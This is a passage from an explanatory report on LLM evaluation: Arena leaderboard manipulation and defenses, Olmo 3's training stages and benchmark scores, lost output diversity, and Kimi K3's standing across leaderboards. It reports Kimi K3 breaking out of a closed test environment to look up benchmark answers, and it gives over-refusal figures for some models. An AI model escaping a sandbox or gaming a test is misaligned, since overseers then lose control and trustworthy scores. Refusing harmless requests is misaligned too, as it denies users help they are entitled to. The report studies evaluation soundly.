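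Changing the mix of prompts can shift rankings even when every vote is honest. The team found the language in which a model ranked highest and added copies of existing battles in that language. Reka Core rose from 33rd to 18th with Hungarian prompts, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 38th to 23rd with Croatian ones. Language was a convenient way to divide the data, but sorting prompts by traits such as creativity or math also raised models by up to 14 places.

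The language results probably overstate how much new prompts would shift the rankings. A language needed only 20 battles to qualify, so a model could win a few by luck, and copying the battles repeated those wins. The paper's regression fits this explanation, since models tended to rise further when their best language had fewer battles.

To test the effect of adding models, the researchers inserted 10 copies of whichever existing model helped the target most, and assumed each copy would win and lose as the original had. One model jumped from 19th to 4th, but most rose between one and seven places. Combining added models with prompts raised one model 45 places, but only nine of the 55 models gained more than 10.

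Models were easiest to move when several others had slightly higher scores. Scores are similarly close on Arena's text leaderboard, which on November 22 listed Claude Opus 5.5 in fifth place with 1507 points and Muse Spark 1.2 in 15th with 1493 (Arena, 2026). This 14-point gap predicts a 52 to 48 split in votes between the two, so a very small change in how often a model wins can move it ten places.

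### Shifts without any cheating

Fleisig and colleagues also checked whether irrelevant models already affect the ranking. They removed one family of models at a time, refitted the scores and compared the order of the remaining models. For each model, the most influential family shifted its rank by one to four places. Other Gemma models, for example, moved a fine-tuned version of Gemma 2 up two places. Claude models had the strongest effect, probably because Claude 3.5 Sonnet had taken part in 14,000 battles, more than any other model.

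Removing a family also removes many votes, which can shift ranks by chance. The team therefore deleted the same number of battles at random and found that losing votes explained some of the movement but not all. When they removed single models, 38% of models moved further than random deletions could move them. However, they ran only five random trials and reported the family with the largest effect on each model, so one to four places is the upper end of what to expect.

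*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) reports larger shifts in another Arena dataset, which has 57,477 votes on 64 models. Removing the most influential model moved 28 others, one by 10 places. The overall order changed little, however, since the paper's rank correlation implies that only about 1.5% of all pairs of models changed order.

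The same paper reports that reversing three well-chosen votes changed which model came first. An outsider cannot reverse other people's votes, so this mainly shows how close the top two models were. Across seven datasets, including two from sports, swapping two competitors so that their confidence intervals no longer overlapped took on average about 13 times as many changes as merely swapping them. Such shifts are therefore much less likely to mislead readers who treat overlapping intervals as a tie, though they still can.

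Oyarhoseini and colleagues connect their result to the way Arena retires models, which Singh and colleagues had criticized. But retiring a model stops new battles without necessarily deleting old ones. Arena's text leaderboard still lists Alpaca-13B, ranked 416th of 427.

Arena can also shift the mix of prompts for a good reason, such as collecting more votes. When it began counting votes from converted chats in May 2026, Arena noted that these chats contained longer and harder requests, with more coding, and warned that scores might change slightly. Such a change helps models that are good at those tasks, as the choice of prompts did in Fleisig's experiment.

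### Entering near copies

Hays and colleagues studied a simpler way to gain places, which is to enter the same model several times. They assumed that voters follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, which rules out reversals like the one in the example with A, B and C. Copies can still raise a developer's rank, as private variants can, because the best of several scores is partly luck. The researchers call this the "lottery ticket" effect. All the copies are public, unlike the variants Meta tested.

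Each copy also becomes a new opponent for every other model, which can help or hurt the original. Hays and colleagues proved that this effect becomes small when there are many models and many votes per pair. An extra copy then raises the developer's chance of first place, as long as the model has a real chance of winning but isn't certain to win.

If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies instead of one, there are 14 models on the board and that developer's chance rises to 5/14, or 36%.

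To estimate the gains on real leaderboards, the team simulated new votes, treating Arena's scores from January 1, 2026 as the models' true quality. A single copy raised some models by about eight places on average on the coding, expert and multi-turn leaderboards, where each pair of models had fewer than 30 votes. The gains were much smaller on the main text leaderboard, which has more votes per pair, and close to zero for the very best and worst models.

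Their remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, requires each developer to rank its own models in advance. If a model then scores above one its developer ranked higher, the leaderboard lowers the first model's score to match. Suppose a developer enters two copies of a model with a true score of 1500, and luck gives one 1490 and the other 1510. On an ordinary leaderboard, the developer always gets 1510 for its best copy. Under the new rule, it gets 1510 only if it ranked the lucky copy first, and otherwise the rule cuts that copy to 1490. The developer's best score therefore averages 1500, the same as for a single entry, and the rule works without identifying which models are copies.

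In the simulations, this removed nearly all of the gain from copies, although a few models still rose by up to about two places. The final rankings were also more accurate, unless developers were very poor judges of their own models.

Developers may have reasons to rank their models dishonestly, though. In one of the paper's examples, a company has a closed model and a slightly worse open-weight one that could win the open-weight category. If the company honestly ranks the closed model first, an unlucky score for that model pulls the open-weight one down too, so the company may do better by reversing the order. Hays and colleagues show that applying the rule separately within each category removes this incentive. In another variant, the rule applies only when two models' confidence intervals overlap, so clear evidence from votes overrides the developer's ranking.

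Models join a real leaderboard one after another, which makes the problem harder. A developer could enter a copy, see its score, rank the next copy above it, and repeat this until one scored well by chance. The researchers leave this case to future work.

### How much it would take on the live leaderboard

Fleisig and colleagues replayed stored votes offline and, for ethical reasons, did not try to change models' rankings on the live site. Their main results on dishonest voting also assume that the voter knows which models are competing.

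Arena's main text leaderboard is far larger than the researchers' dataset. They give its size as more than 5 million votes, and by November 22 Arena's page showed 9,241,799. When they varied their dataset from a quarter of its original size to twice its original size, manipulating the same share of votes produced about the same rise, so the number of votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the total. If this holds at 9.2 million votes, a rise of two or three places, which took 2% of the votes, would require about 185,000, and the largest rises, which used 10%, would require more than 900,000. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the researchers' largest test, which had only about 200,000 votes. Still, manipulation on this scale would be hard to hide on the main leaderboard. Arena's code and search leaderboards, which the paper describes as similar in size to its dataset, are easier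 targets.

Adding models has also become harder. In April 2026, Arena's policy allowed any model generally available to the public, but the current policy accepts only "first-party foundation models". This should keep out copies of someone else's open-weight model, though a developer can still enter several versions of its own.

### Defenses

To limit how much added models can shift rankings, Fleisig and colleagues propose borrowing from another voting rule, the *harmonic* Borda count, which gives a voter's first choice 1 point, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. Kiribati has used the ordinary Borda count in some elections, and Nauru has used the harmonic one. Political scientists have documented strategic voting and nominations in both countries, but found them much less effective in Nauru.

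Most Arena voters never compare all the models, so the researchers adapted the rule. They first rank the models by how they do in head-to-head matches, then give the wins of the model in place $r$ the weight

$$w = (1-\beta)+\frac{\beta}{r}$$

and fit Bradley-Terry scores to the weighted wins. With $\beta=0$, this is the ordinary method. With $\beta=0.75$, a win by the top model counts as 1 and a win by the tenth counts as 0.325, so adding weak models changes less. The table shows how far added models could then raise a target. The last column is a rank correlation, calculated without any manipulation.

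| $\beta$ | Average of each model's largest rise | Largest rise for any model | Correlation with the ordinary ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.74 | 15 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 2.74 | 14 | 0.993 |
| 0.5 | 2.63 | 10 | 0.974 |
| 0.75 | 2.81 | 8 | 0.946 |
| 1 | 4.39 | 12 | 0.852 |

The researchers prefer 0.75, which cuts the largest rise from 15 places to 8. The average rise stays about the same, so the method prevents only extreme jumps. It also has a drawback when nobody is cheating, because a correlation of 0.946 means about 2.7% of pairs change places. The researchers chose 0.75 using the same data they used to measure its benefit, so the best setting might differ on another leaderboard.

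To counter dishonest votes, the paper suggests requiring voters to log in, looking for those whose choices consistently help one model, and stopping them from skipping many battles until their target model appears. A group of people who each cast a few dishonest votes would still be hard to detect.

Checks for dishonest votes do not help when someone shifts a ranking through their choice of prompts, since the votes can be sincere. Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight, so that a large number of Hungarian questions cannot dominate the result. The leaderboard's owner would then have to decide what counts as a group. If each language were a group, Hungarian would count as much as English, which might suit a general test of language ability but would poorly represent what most of Arena's visitors ask.

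## Olmo 3 and what each training stage does to its scores

To see how training changes a model's scores, researchers need a copy of the model from after each stage. Most developers publish only the finished model, but Ai2 publishes the weights from every stage of Olmo 3, along with the training data and code. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two assistants: Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly. Each has a 7-billion-parameter and a 32-billion-parameter version.

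### What replaced the labelers

Both assistants go through three stages that line up with InstructGPT's, but the suppliers have changed.

| | InstructGPT | Olmo 3 Think 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 12,725 prompts, answered by contractors | 2.27 million examples, answered mostly by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 |
| Preference data | 33,207 prompts, with answers ranked by contractors | 150,000 pairs, with Qwen3-32B's answer preferred to Qwen3-0.6B's |
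| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 prompts, scored by a reward model | 104,869 prompts, scored by automatic checks and a model judge |
| Penalty for drifting | Yes | None |

No one compares pairs of answers in any of Olmo's training stages. People still supply many of the prompts, including real conversations from a public dataset called WildChat. The researchers also run what they call a "vibe test", reading answers to a set of test questions before choosing which version of the model to keep. Other human preferences presumably reach Olmo only through the models it learns from, as they did with Alpaca.

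About two thirds of the SFT examples are math or code, and about 4% concern safety. For many coding prompts, QwQ-32B wrote up to 16 answers, and the team kept those that passed tests written by GPT-4.1.

For the DPO stage, the team has a large model and a very small one answer the same prompt and assumes, without using a judge, that the large model's answer is better. That must sometimes be wrong, but it is right often enough to help. A development version of the 7B model averaged 70.3 on ten tests after SFT. More SFT on Qwen3-32B's answers lowered the average to 64.5, while using DPO instead, with the same answers paired with the small model's, raised it to 72.9. Zephyr's developers had seen something similar when they trained on the answers GPT-4 had rated highest. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that Olmo had already learned from better examples, so it gained nothing by imitating these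 but could still learn from the contrast between the large and small models' answers.

For the Instruct model, the team added pairs of answers chosen by GPT-4.1. The first attempt used a better judge and better answers than Ai2's previous recipe, but scores didn't improve, apparently because all the answers were good. Scores rose once the team included answers from weak models and always used the worst answer as the rejected one. Zephyr's developers had picked the rejected answer at random.

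### Verifiable rewards and GRPO

A *verifiable reward* comes from a program that checks the answer. For math, Olmo's program compares the final answer with a known one and gives 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For code, it runs tests. For instructions such as a word limit, it gives 1 only if the answer meets every requirement. The program checks only the result, so a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning gets the full reward.

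Chat answers have no such check, so a model judge, Qwen3-32B, scores them between 0 and 1. Chat prompts make up about a fifth of the Think model's reinforcement learning data. The judge's published instructions list helpfulness, accuracy, creativity and level of detail, but not harm.

Ai2 trains on these rewards with a version of *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). The model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, here eight, and each answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average:

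$$A_i = r(x,y_i)-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r(x,y_j)$$

If two of eight answers to a math problem are correct, the average reward is 0.25. The correct answers have an advantage of 0.75 and the others −0.25, so training makes the correct ones more likely and the others less likely. PPO usually needs a second network to estimate the expected reward, while GRPO uses the group's average. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Ai2 drops such groups and draws new prompts to fill the batch.

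The original GRPO also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This would raise a correct answer's advantage from 0.875 to 2.65 when one answer in eight is correct, but only from 0.5 to 1 when four are. Ai2 left out the division because it gives too much weight to very hard or very easy questions.

For one prompt, the 7B Think model's training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

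$$\frac{1}{\sum_i |y_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}\,A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,0.8,\,1.272)\,A_i\Big)$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the current probability of its token $t$ divided by the probability when the model wrote it. The clip function keeps this ratio between 0.8 and 1.272. Making a token in a good answer more likely therefore stops improving the objective once its probability has risen by 27.2%, and making a token in a bad answer less likely stops improving it once its probability has fallen by 20%. Every token in an answer has the same advantage, so the method doesn't identify which reasoning step went wrong.

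Clipping limits each update, but nothing ties the model to its starting point, because Ai2 removed the drift penalty that OpenAI and Meta had used. Ettinger and colleagues report that removing the penalty did not cause over-optimization, but their experiments show that this depended on the mix of prompts. When they trained only on instructions a program could check, AlpacaEval scores fell as IFEval scores rose. Adding the other kinds of prompts, including chat scored by the judge, kept both scores high.

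### The Think model, stage by stage

The table shows the 7B model's scores after each stage, averaged over three runs. IFBench, like IFEval, tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. Ai2's version of AlpacaEval corrects for response length but uses GPT-4.1 as the judge, so its scores cannot be compared with those on the public leaderboard.

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
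|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| MMLU | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| IFBench | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Safety | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |

SFT alone brought the model close to its final score on MATH. DPO raised its AlpacaEval score by 6.7 points but lowered its MATH score by 2 points, which reinforcement learning recovered. The last 1.5 points on AlpacaEval could be noise. Ai2 found that a model's AlpacaEval score typically has a standard deviation of 1.24 points between runs, so the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about 1 point.

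Reinforcement learning helped most with following instructions. The training prompts used the same types of requirement as IFEval, so the 12.3-point gain on that benchmark is partly the result of practice for the test. But the score on IFBench, which Ai2 reserved for requirements the model had not trained on, rose by 13.3 points, so the skill carried over to new requirements.

Ai2 later extended the 32B model's reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300 and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. Its score on IFBench, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1, and its safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 74.2 to 69.1, so a ranking based on AlpacaEval alone would place the older model higher.

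### The Instruct model

Instruct starts from the Think model's SFT version and then has its own three stages, with answers that contain no reasoning.

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.2 | 20.4 | 32.5 |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| IFEval | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 |
| IFBench | 27.4 | 29.3 | 32.3 |
| AlpacaEval | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
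| Safety | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |

DPO nearly doubled the AlpacaEval score. Some of that gain may be circular, because GPT-4.1 wrote many of the SFT answers, chose some of the preferred answers for DPO and then graded the test. Reinforcement learning raised the MATH score by almost 8 points but slightly lowered the AlpacaEval and safety scores. In the 32B Instruct model, the AlpacaEval score fell much further at this stage, from 69.7 to 59.8.

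Preferred answers in the DPO data tended to be longer than rejected ones, so for chat the team kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens. This lowered scores on math tests, but the researchers almost always preferred the more concise model in vibe tests. At 7 billion parameters, that model also scored higher after reinforcement learning.

Ai2 is unusually frank about why it reports AlpacaEval. In an appendix that parodies a chatbot's style, the team writes, "We're incentivized to maximize the benchmark—even if we don't like it." A small lab needs the attention a high score brings, and few other tests measure ordinary chat.

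### What the safety score contains

The safety score is the average of six tests, several of which use *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. A classifier called WildGuard labels the answers. These are the 7B Think model's final results:

| Test | What earns points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DoAnythingNow | Refusing harmful requests inside a well-known type of jailbreak | 23.4 |
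| HarmBench | Responding safely to harmful requests | 75.4 |
| TrustLLM-JailbreakTrigger | Refusing requests that use 13 jailbreak methods | 72.0 |
| WildJailbreak | Refusing disguised harmful requests (39.0) and answering harmless lookalikes (98.8) | 68.9 |
| WildGuard-Test | Responding safely to adversarial prompts | 93.8 |
| XSTest | Refusing unsafe prompts and answering safe ones | 90.9 |

The six scores total 424.4, an average of 70.7. The model has a serious weakness that isn't apparent from the average, since it refused fewer than a quarter of the DoAnythingNow requests.

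It also penalizes over-refusal only lightly. A program that refused everything would get 100 on four of the tests, 50 on WildJailbreak and 44 on XSTest, where 200 of the 450 prompts are unsafe. Its average would be about 82, well above Olmo 3 Think's. Among the models Ai2 compared with its 32B Think model, K2-V2 70B had the highest safety score, 88.5, but answered only 5.7% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts. Some of Olmo 3.1's improvement also came with more over-refusal. It refused 71.7% of WildJailbreak's harmful requests, up from 25.6%, but answered 92.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99.7%.

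### Why chat and safety ranks go together

Ai2 tested six other reasoning models of similar size alongside its 7B Think model, so readers can compare all seven models' ranks on AlpacaEval and safety.

| Model | AlpacaEval (rank) | Safety (rank) | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B Think | 73.5 (1) | 82.9 (1) | 0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 60.5 (2) | 68.3 (4) | 4 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B v2 | 58.0 (3) | 72.1 (2) | 1 |
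| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 52.1 (4) | 70.7 (3) | 1 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 24.0 (5) | 31.6 (6) | 1 |
| OpenReasoning Nemotron 7B | 8.6 (6) | 30.3 (7) | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7.7 (7) | 54.0 (5) | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 12. For $n$ models without ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

$$1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\times 12}{7\times 48} \approx 0.79$$

where $d$ is a model's difference in rank. On these seven models, then, a better chat rank usually comes with a better safety rank.

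This doesn't mean that making a model more pleasant to talk to makes it safer. The bottom three models were trained mainly to reason. OpenThinker3, for example, was trained on math, code and science and scores 94.5 on MATH, about the same as Olmo. A developer who leaves out both chat and safety data will get low scores on both, whether or not either affects the other. Among the other four models the correlation is only 0.4, though four models are too few to show much.

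Olmo's own versions are a better comparison because they share a base model and a developer. The 7B Instruct model scores 11 points lower than Think on AlpacaEval and 17 points higher on safety. In the 32B Think model, longer reinforcement learning also moved the two scores in opposite directions.

### Less varied answers

AlpacaEval's judge and Arena's voters see one answer from each model at a time, so their rankings can't show whether a model would give everyone much the same answer. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured this with Olmo 3's published checkpoints. They had 13 versions of the 7B model answer each prompt 16 times, on 15 tasks from summarization to story writing. They used another model to turn each final answer into a vector representing its meaning, then averaged the distance between pairs of answers. The average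 was 0.32 for the base model, 0.12 for Think and 0.11 for Instruct.

The table shows how much each stage changed this measure of variety, in percentage points of the base model's level. Ai2 trained the RL-Zero models with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

| | SFT | DPO | RL | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
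| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues think the Think model lost so much variety during SFT because its training answers came from only two teacher models, while Instruct's came from more sources. This explanation fits the numbers, but the comparison is not a controlled test because the two models also differ in other ways. Turning off Think's written reasoning did not bring the variety back.

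Some of the loss in variety is desirable, because wrong answers add variety. On GSM8K's math problems, the base model got about half of its 16 attempts right, and Think got about 15. The researchers therefore also measured variety among correct answers only. On one coding test, HumanEval, less than 10% of the loss remained, so nearly all of it came from removing errors. On math, 57–64% of the loss remained, and on IFEval, 83%. RL-Zero kept its variety but solved only 50–61% of the GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think.

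The loss of variety is harder to justify when there is no single right answer. The Think model lost 78% of its variety on PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values. In story writing, the base model's 16 answers amounted to about 6.9 distinct stories, compared with 2.6 for either assistant. A model judge still preferred the assistants' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. A leaderboard would show that win rate, but not that people using the same prompt would keep getting similar stories.

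### The recipe in 2026

Other developers have rearranged the stages. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 400-billion-parameter model trained with SFT and a short reinforcement learning stage, but no DPO. The SFT data combines public instruction data with human-written prompts and instructions generated by stronger models. For reinforcement learning, the team uses verifiable rewards where it can and elsewhere a learned reward model, a part of the InstructGPT recipe that Olmo 3 dropped. The developers spent most of their computing time on pretraining and call the result a preview.

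The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which also built K2-V2, put SFT last when training the 375-billion-parameter model in *K2-Horizon* (2026). The team first trained five copies of the model with reinforcement learning, each for a different area, such as search, tool use or scientific reasoning. It then merged their weights, much as hobbyists had done on the Open LLM Leaderboard, and used SFT to fix what the merged model still did badly. The K2-Horizon family uses very little preference data. The 3.7B and 7B models train on it briefly in a final stage, with pairs taken from their own repetitive outputs, to stop them getting stuck in loops.

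*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) and *InfiX-V1* (2026) also describe training separate specialists and distilling them into a single model. Solar Open 2 uses twelve specialists, including one for coding and one for office work.

Developers who train on other models' answers now have to remove traces of those models from the data. In one snapshot of the K2 Team's generated data, 9.2% of the examples referred to a "desired oververbosity" level that appeared nowhere in the prompt. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which generated those examples, tend to do this. Many of the models the team used also called themselves Claude or ChatGPT in their reasoning. The team rejects such examples so that its own models don't learn these behaviors.

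## Kimi K3 on several leaderboards in 2026

Kimi K3, one of the models that left traces in the K2 Team's data, was the strongest open-weight model of the summer. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, announced it in July 2026 and launched an upgrade, K3.1 Pro, in October. Arena's text board ranks K3.1 Pro seven places below K3, but K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models on an index built from test scores.

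Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot's announcement (Kimi, 2026). *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that the model uses 104 billion of them for each token. Anyone can download the weights, but Moonshot recommends running the model on at least 64 accelerator chips.

### Nine teachers and one student

*Kimi K2* (2025) describes how Moonshot trained an earlier model, K2, with a single joint stage of reinforcement learning in real and simulated environments. K2 came fifth on Arena in July 2025.

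For K3, Moonshot split this stage up. According to *Kimi K3*, a set of research notes on Moonshot's technical report, the company started with supervised fine-tuning, then used reinforcement learning to produce nine specialist models, and then distilled all nine into one. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* adds that Moonshot trained one specialist for each combination of three subject areas and three levels of reasoning effort, meaning how much the model writes to itself before it answers. Solar Open 2 and InfiX-V1 were developed in much the same way.

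The notes call the last step *on-policy distillation*. Alpaca and Vicuna learned by imitating text that another model had written. In on-policy distillation the student writes the answer itself, and a teacher's probabilities show where the teacher would have written something else. The usual version of the method makes this quantity as small as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

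Here $\pi$ is the student. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, that token adds log 10, or 2.3, and training makes the student less likely to write it. If the two agree, the token adds nothing. The expression is InstructGPT's drift penalty with the teacher in place of the SFT model. OpenAI used it to keep a model near its starting point, and here it pulls the student towards a better model. The student also gets corrections on its own mistakes, which a fixed set of the teacher's answers may never contain.

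From the SFT stage onward, Moonshot trained K3 with its weights rounded to four bits each, so that the model would learn to work at that precision. The weights still take up about 1.4 terabytes at half a byte per parameter.

Moonshot warns that because K3's training concentrated on long, difficult tasks, the model may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous. The company also says K3's output can become unstable if the surrounding software fails to pass its earlier reasoning back to it. An outside tester who gets this wrong could therefore underrate the model. Moonshot concedes a "noticeable gap in user experience" between K3 and the best closed models of the time, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

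Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training. On Moonshot's own stress test, the share of false claims fell from 23.4% to 8.3%.

The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The nine teachers were Moonshot's own models, but another company's outputs could still have entered at the SFT stage.

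### More points and a lower rank

K3 entered the top ten of Arena's text board within days of its announcement. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on Arena by the Chinese technology site IT之家, reproduces the scores with their confidence intervals. The table also includes two weeks in November from later IT之家 reports.

| Week in 2026 | K3 | K3.1 Pro | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 13–19 | 9th, 1486 ±11 | – | Claude Fable 5, 1507 ±7 |
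| November 9–15 | 20th, 1487 ±4 | 24th, 1485 ±10 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1526 ±10 |
| November 16–22 | 22nd, 1488 ±4 | 29th, 1482 ±8 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1527 ±10 |

Between July and late November, K3's score rose two points, but it fell 13 places. Voters liked it about as much as before relative to older models, but Google, Meta and Anthropic had released newer models that voters liked slightly more. K3 ended in 22nd place, 39 points behind the leader. By Arena's formula, it should still win about 44 of every 100 votes against the leader, since $1/(1+10^{39/400})\approx 0.44$.

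K3 and K3.1 Pro, six points apart, are statistically tied. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the 95% margin on the difference is $\sqrt{4^2+8^2}$, or about 9 points, so the interval includes zero. K3.1 Pro had only 6,658 votes, against 44,364 for K3. The top of its interval, 1490, equals the score of the model in 18th place. In the last week its score fell by three points and its rank by five places, at least three of which went to models that had just joined the board.

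Arena also runs a board for *frontend* code, the part of a website or app that people see and use. K3 entered it in first place in July with 1679 points, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). By late November it had dropped to 22nd there too, but on this board K3.1 Pro was clearly ahead of it. The figures are from IT之家, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Arena board, November 16–22 | K3 | K3.1 Pro | Leader | K3.1 Pro's expected share of votes against the leader |
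|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1488 ±4 | 1482 ±8 | 1527 ±10 | 44% |
| Frontend | 1659 ±6 | 1683 ±9 | 1824 ±16 | 31% |

K3.1 Pro ranked higher on the frontend board (17th) than on the text board (29th), but it was much further behind the leader on the frontend board. A model's rank depends on how many models score between it and the leader, so the expected share of votes better measures the distance.

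Models' scores differ more on the frontend board than on the text board, perhaps because voters can see whether a page works. Four Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.6, Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2) all scored 1503 or 1504 on the text board that week. Arena's visitors apparently found successive generations of Claude about equally good to chat with, although the same models' scores differ widely on harder tests.

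### Putting many tests on one scale

On December 3, K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the Progress Index, more than any other open-weight model. Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used these scores to measure how long open-weight models take to catch up. Its comparison implies that Fable 5 scored below 337, more than 31 points behind Fable 5.2, although Arena's voters could not tell the two Fable models apart.

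The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes the index. In Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, it defines the index as an estimate of general capability from *item response theory*, applied to all its evaluations. Psychologists developed that theory to compare people who had sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the version behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. It gives every model a capability and every test a difficulty, on the same scale. A standard formula of this kind predicts the score of model $m$ on test $b$ as:

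$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\big)$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability and $D_b$ is the test's difficulty, the capability at which a model gets half the marks. The slope $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. With a slope of 1, the equation is the Bradley-Terry formula for a match between a model and a test.

The method can compare models that have no test in common. Suppose every slope is 1 and the easy test has a difficulty of 0. Model A scored 88% on the easy test, so its capability is 2, and 50% on a hard test, so that test's difficulty is also 2. Model B took only the easy test and scored 73%, so its capability is 1. Model C took only the hard test and also scored 73%, so its capability is 3. Because A took both tests, B and C can be placed on the same scale, where C is two units above B although their raw scores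 are equal.

Tests become less useful over time, so leaderboards replace them. The Open LLM Leaderboard had to archive its scores when it replaced its six tests. Artificial Analysis's better-known Intelligence Index is a weighted average whose tests also change between versions. K3 scored 57.1 on version 4.1 soon after its launch, fourth of 580 models and 2.8 points behind Fable 5, but that score can't be compared with scores on the current version, 5.0.1. Item response theory keeps old and new models on one scale as long as enough models have been run on both old and new tests. Epoch AI has used its index in this way to estimate that the training computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

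A single capability score assumes that one number can describe a model, which fits K3 poorly. Mozilla points out that K3 ranked first on the frontend board but trailed Fable 5 by 92 points on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work such as reports and spreadsheets. On the usual Elo scale, K3 would win about 37% of comparisons with Fable 5 on that test. A single score averages over such differences, and the result depends on which kinds of test are most common in the index.

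The theory and the weighted average both leave older problems with tests and judges unsolved. Constantin reports that K3 broke out of a closed test environment in August and looked up a benchmark's answers online. Language models also grade the simulated office projects that make up 15% of the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. To reduce favoritism within a model family, the company uses two panels of judges, one to check answers against criteria and one to compare pairs of answers. Each panel has one model from Anthropic, one from OpenAI and one from Google. All the judges are closed models, so none belongs to the same family as an open-weight model such as K3.

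Unlike the Open LLM Leaderboard, the index rewards some restraint. One of its nine tests gives a third of its marks for a low rate of made-up answers, so a model can lose points by guessing. Another gives no credit for an office task if the model breaks a rule while doing it. None of the nine tests checks whether a model refuses a harmful request.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

For each open-weight model, Raschka looks for the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. Fable 5.1 reached K3.1 Pro's level 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on November 4. On December 3 the gap was 93 days, because another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model.

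Other organizations measure the lag differently. Epoch AI averages it over several months, using the ECI for general ability and a separate version for hacking. Mozilla used data from the evaluation group METR on the length of tasks that models can complete. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran hacking tests, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports the result.

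| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 93 days |
| AISI, August 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

Much of the spread comes from when the lag is measured. K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in late July. If no other open-weight model had overtaken it, the lag would have grown by a day every day to nearly 200 days by early November, then dropped to 64 when K3.1 Pro's weights came out. The average over that period would be close to five months, although the lag on each release day was about two or three months, so both figures can be right. The lag also depends on whether release means app access or downloadable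 weights. K3.1 Pro was available through Moonshot's own apps from October 23, 52 days after Fable 5.1 reached its level, but nobody could download it yet.

The choice of skill matters more, since open-weight models are further behind at hacking than in general on both Epoch's tests and AISI's. This may be because developers train hardest for the coding and reasoning tests that everyone reports. If so, public tests understate the general lag on work that no developer has trained for. Raschka notes that closed developers may also have reached a given score earlier with unreleased models, which no public index can count.

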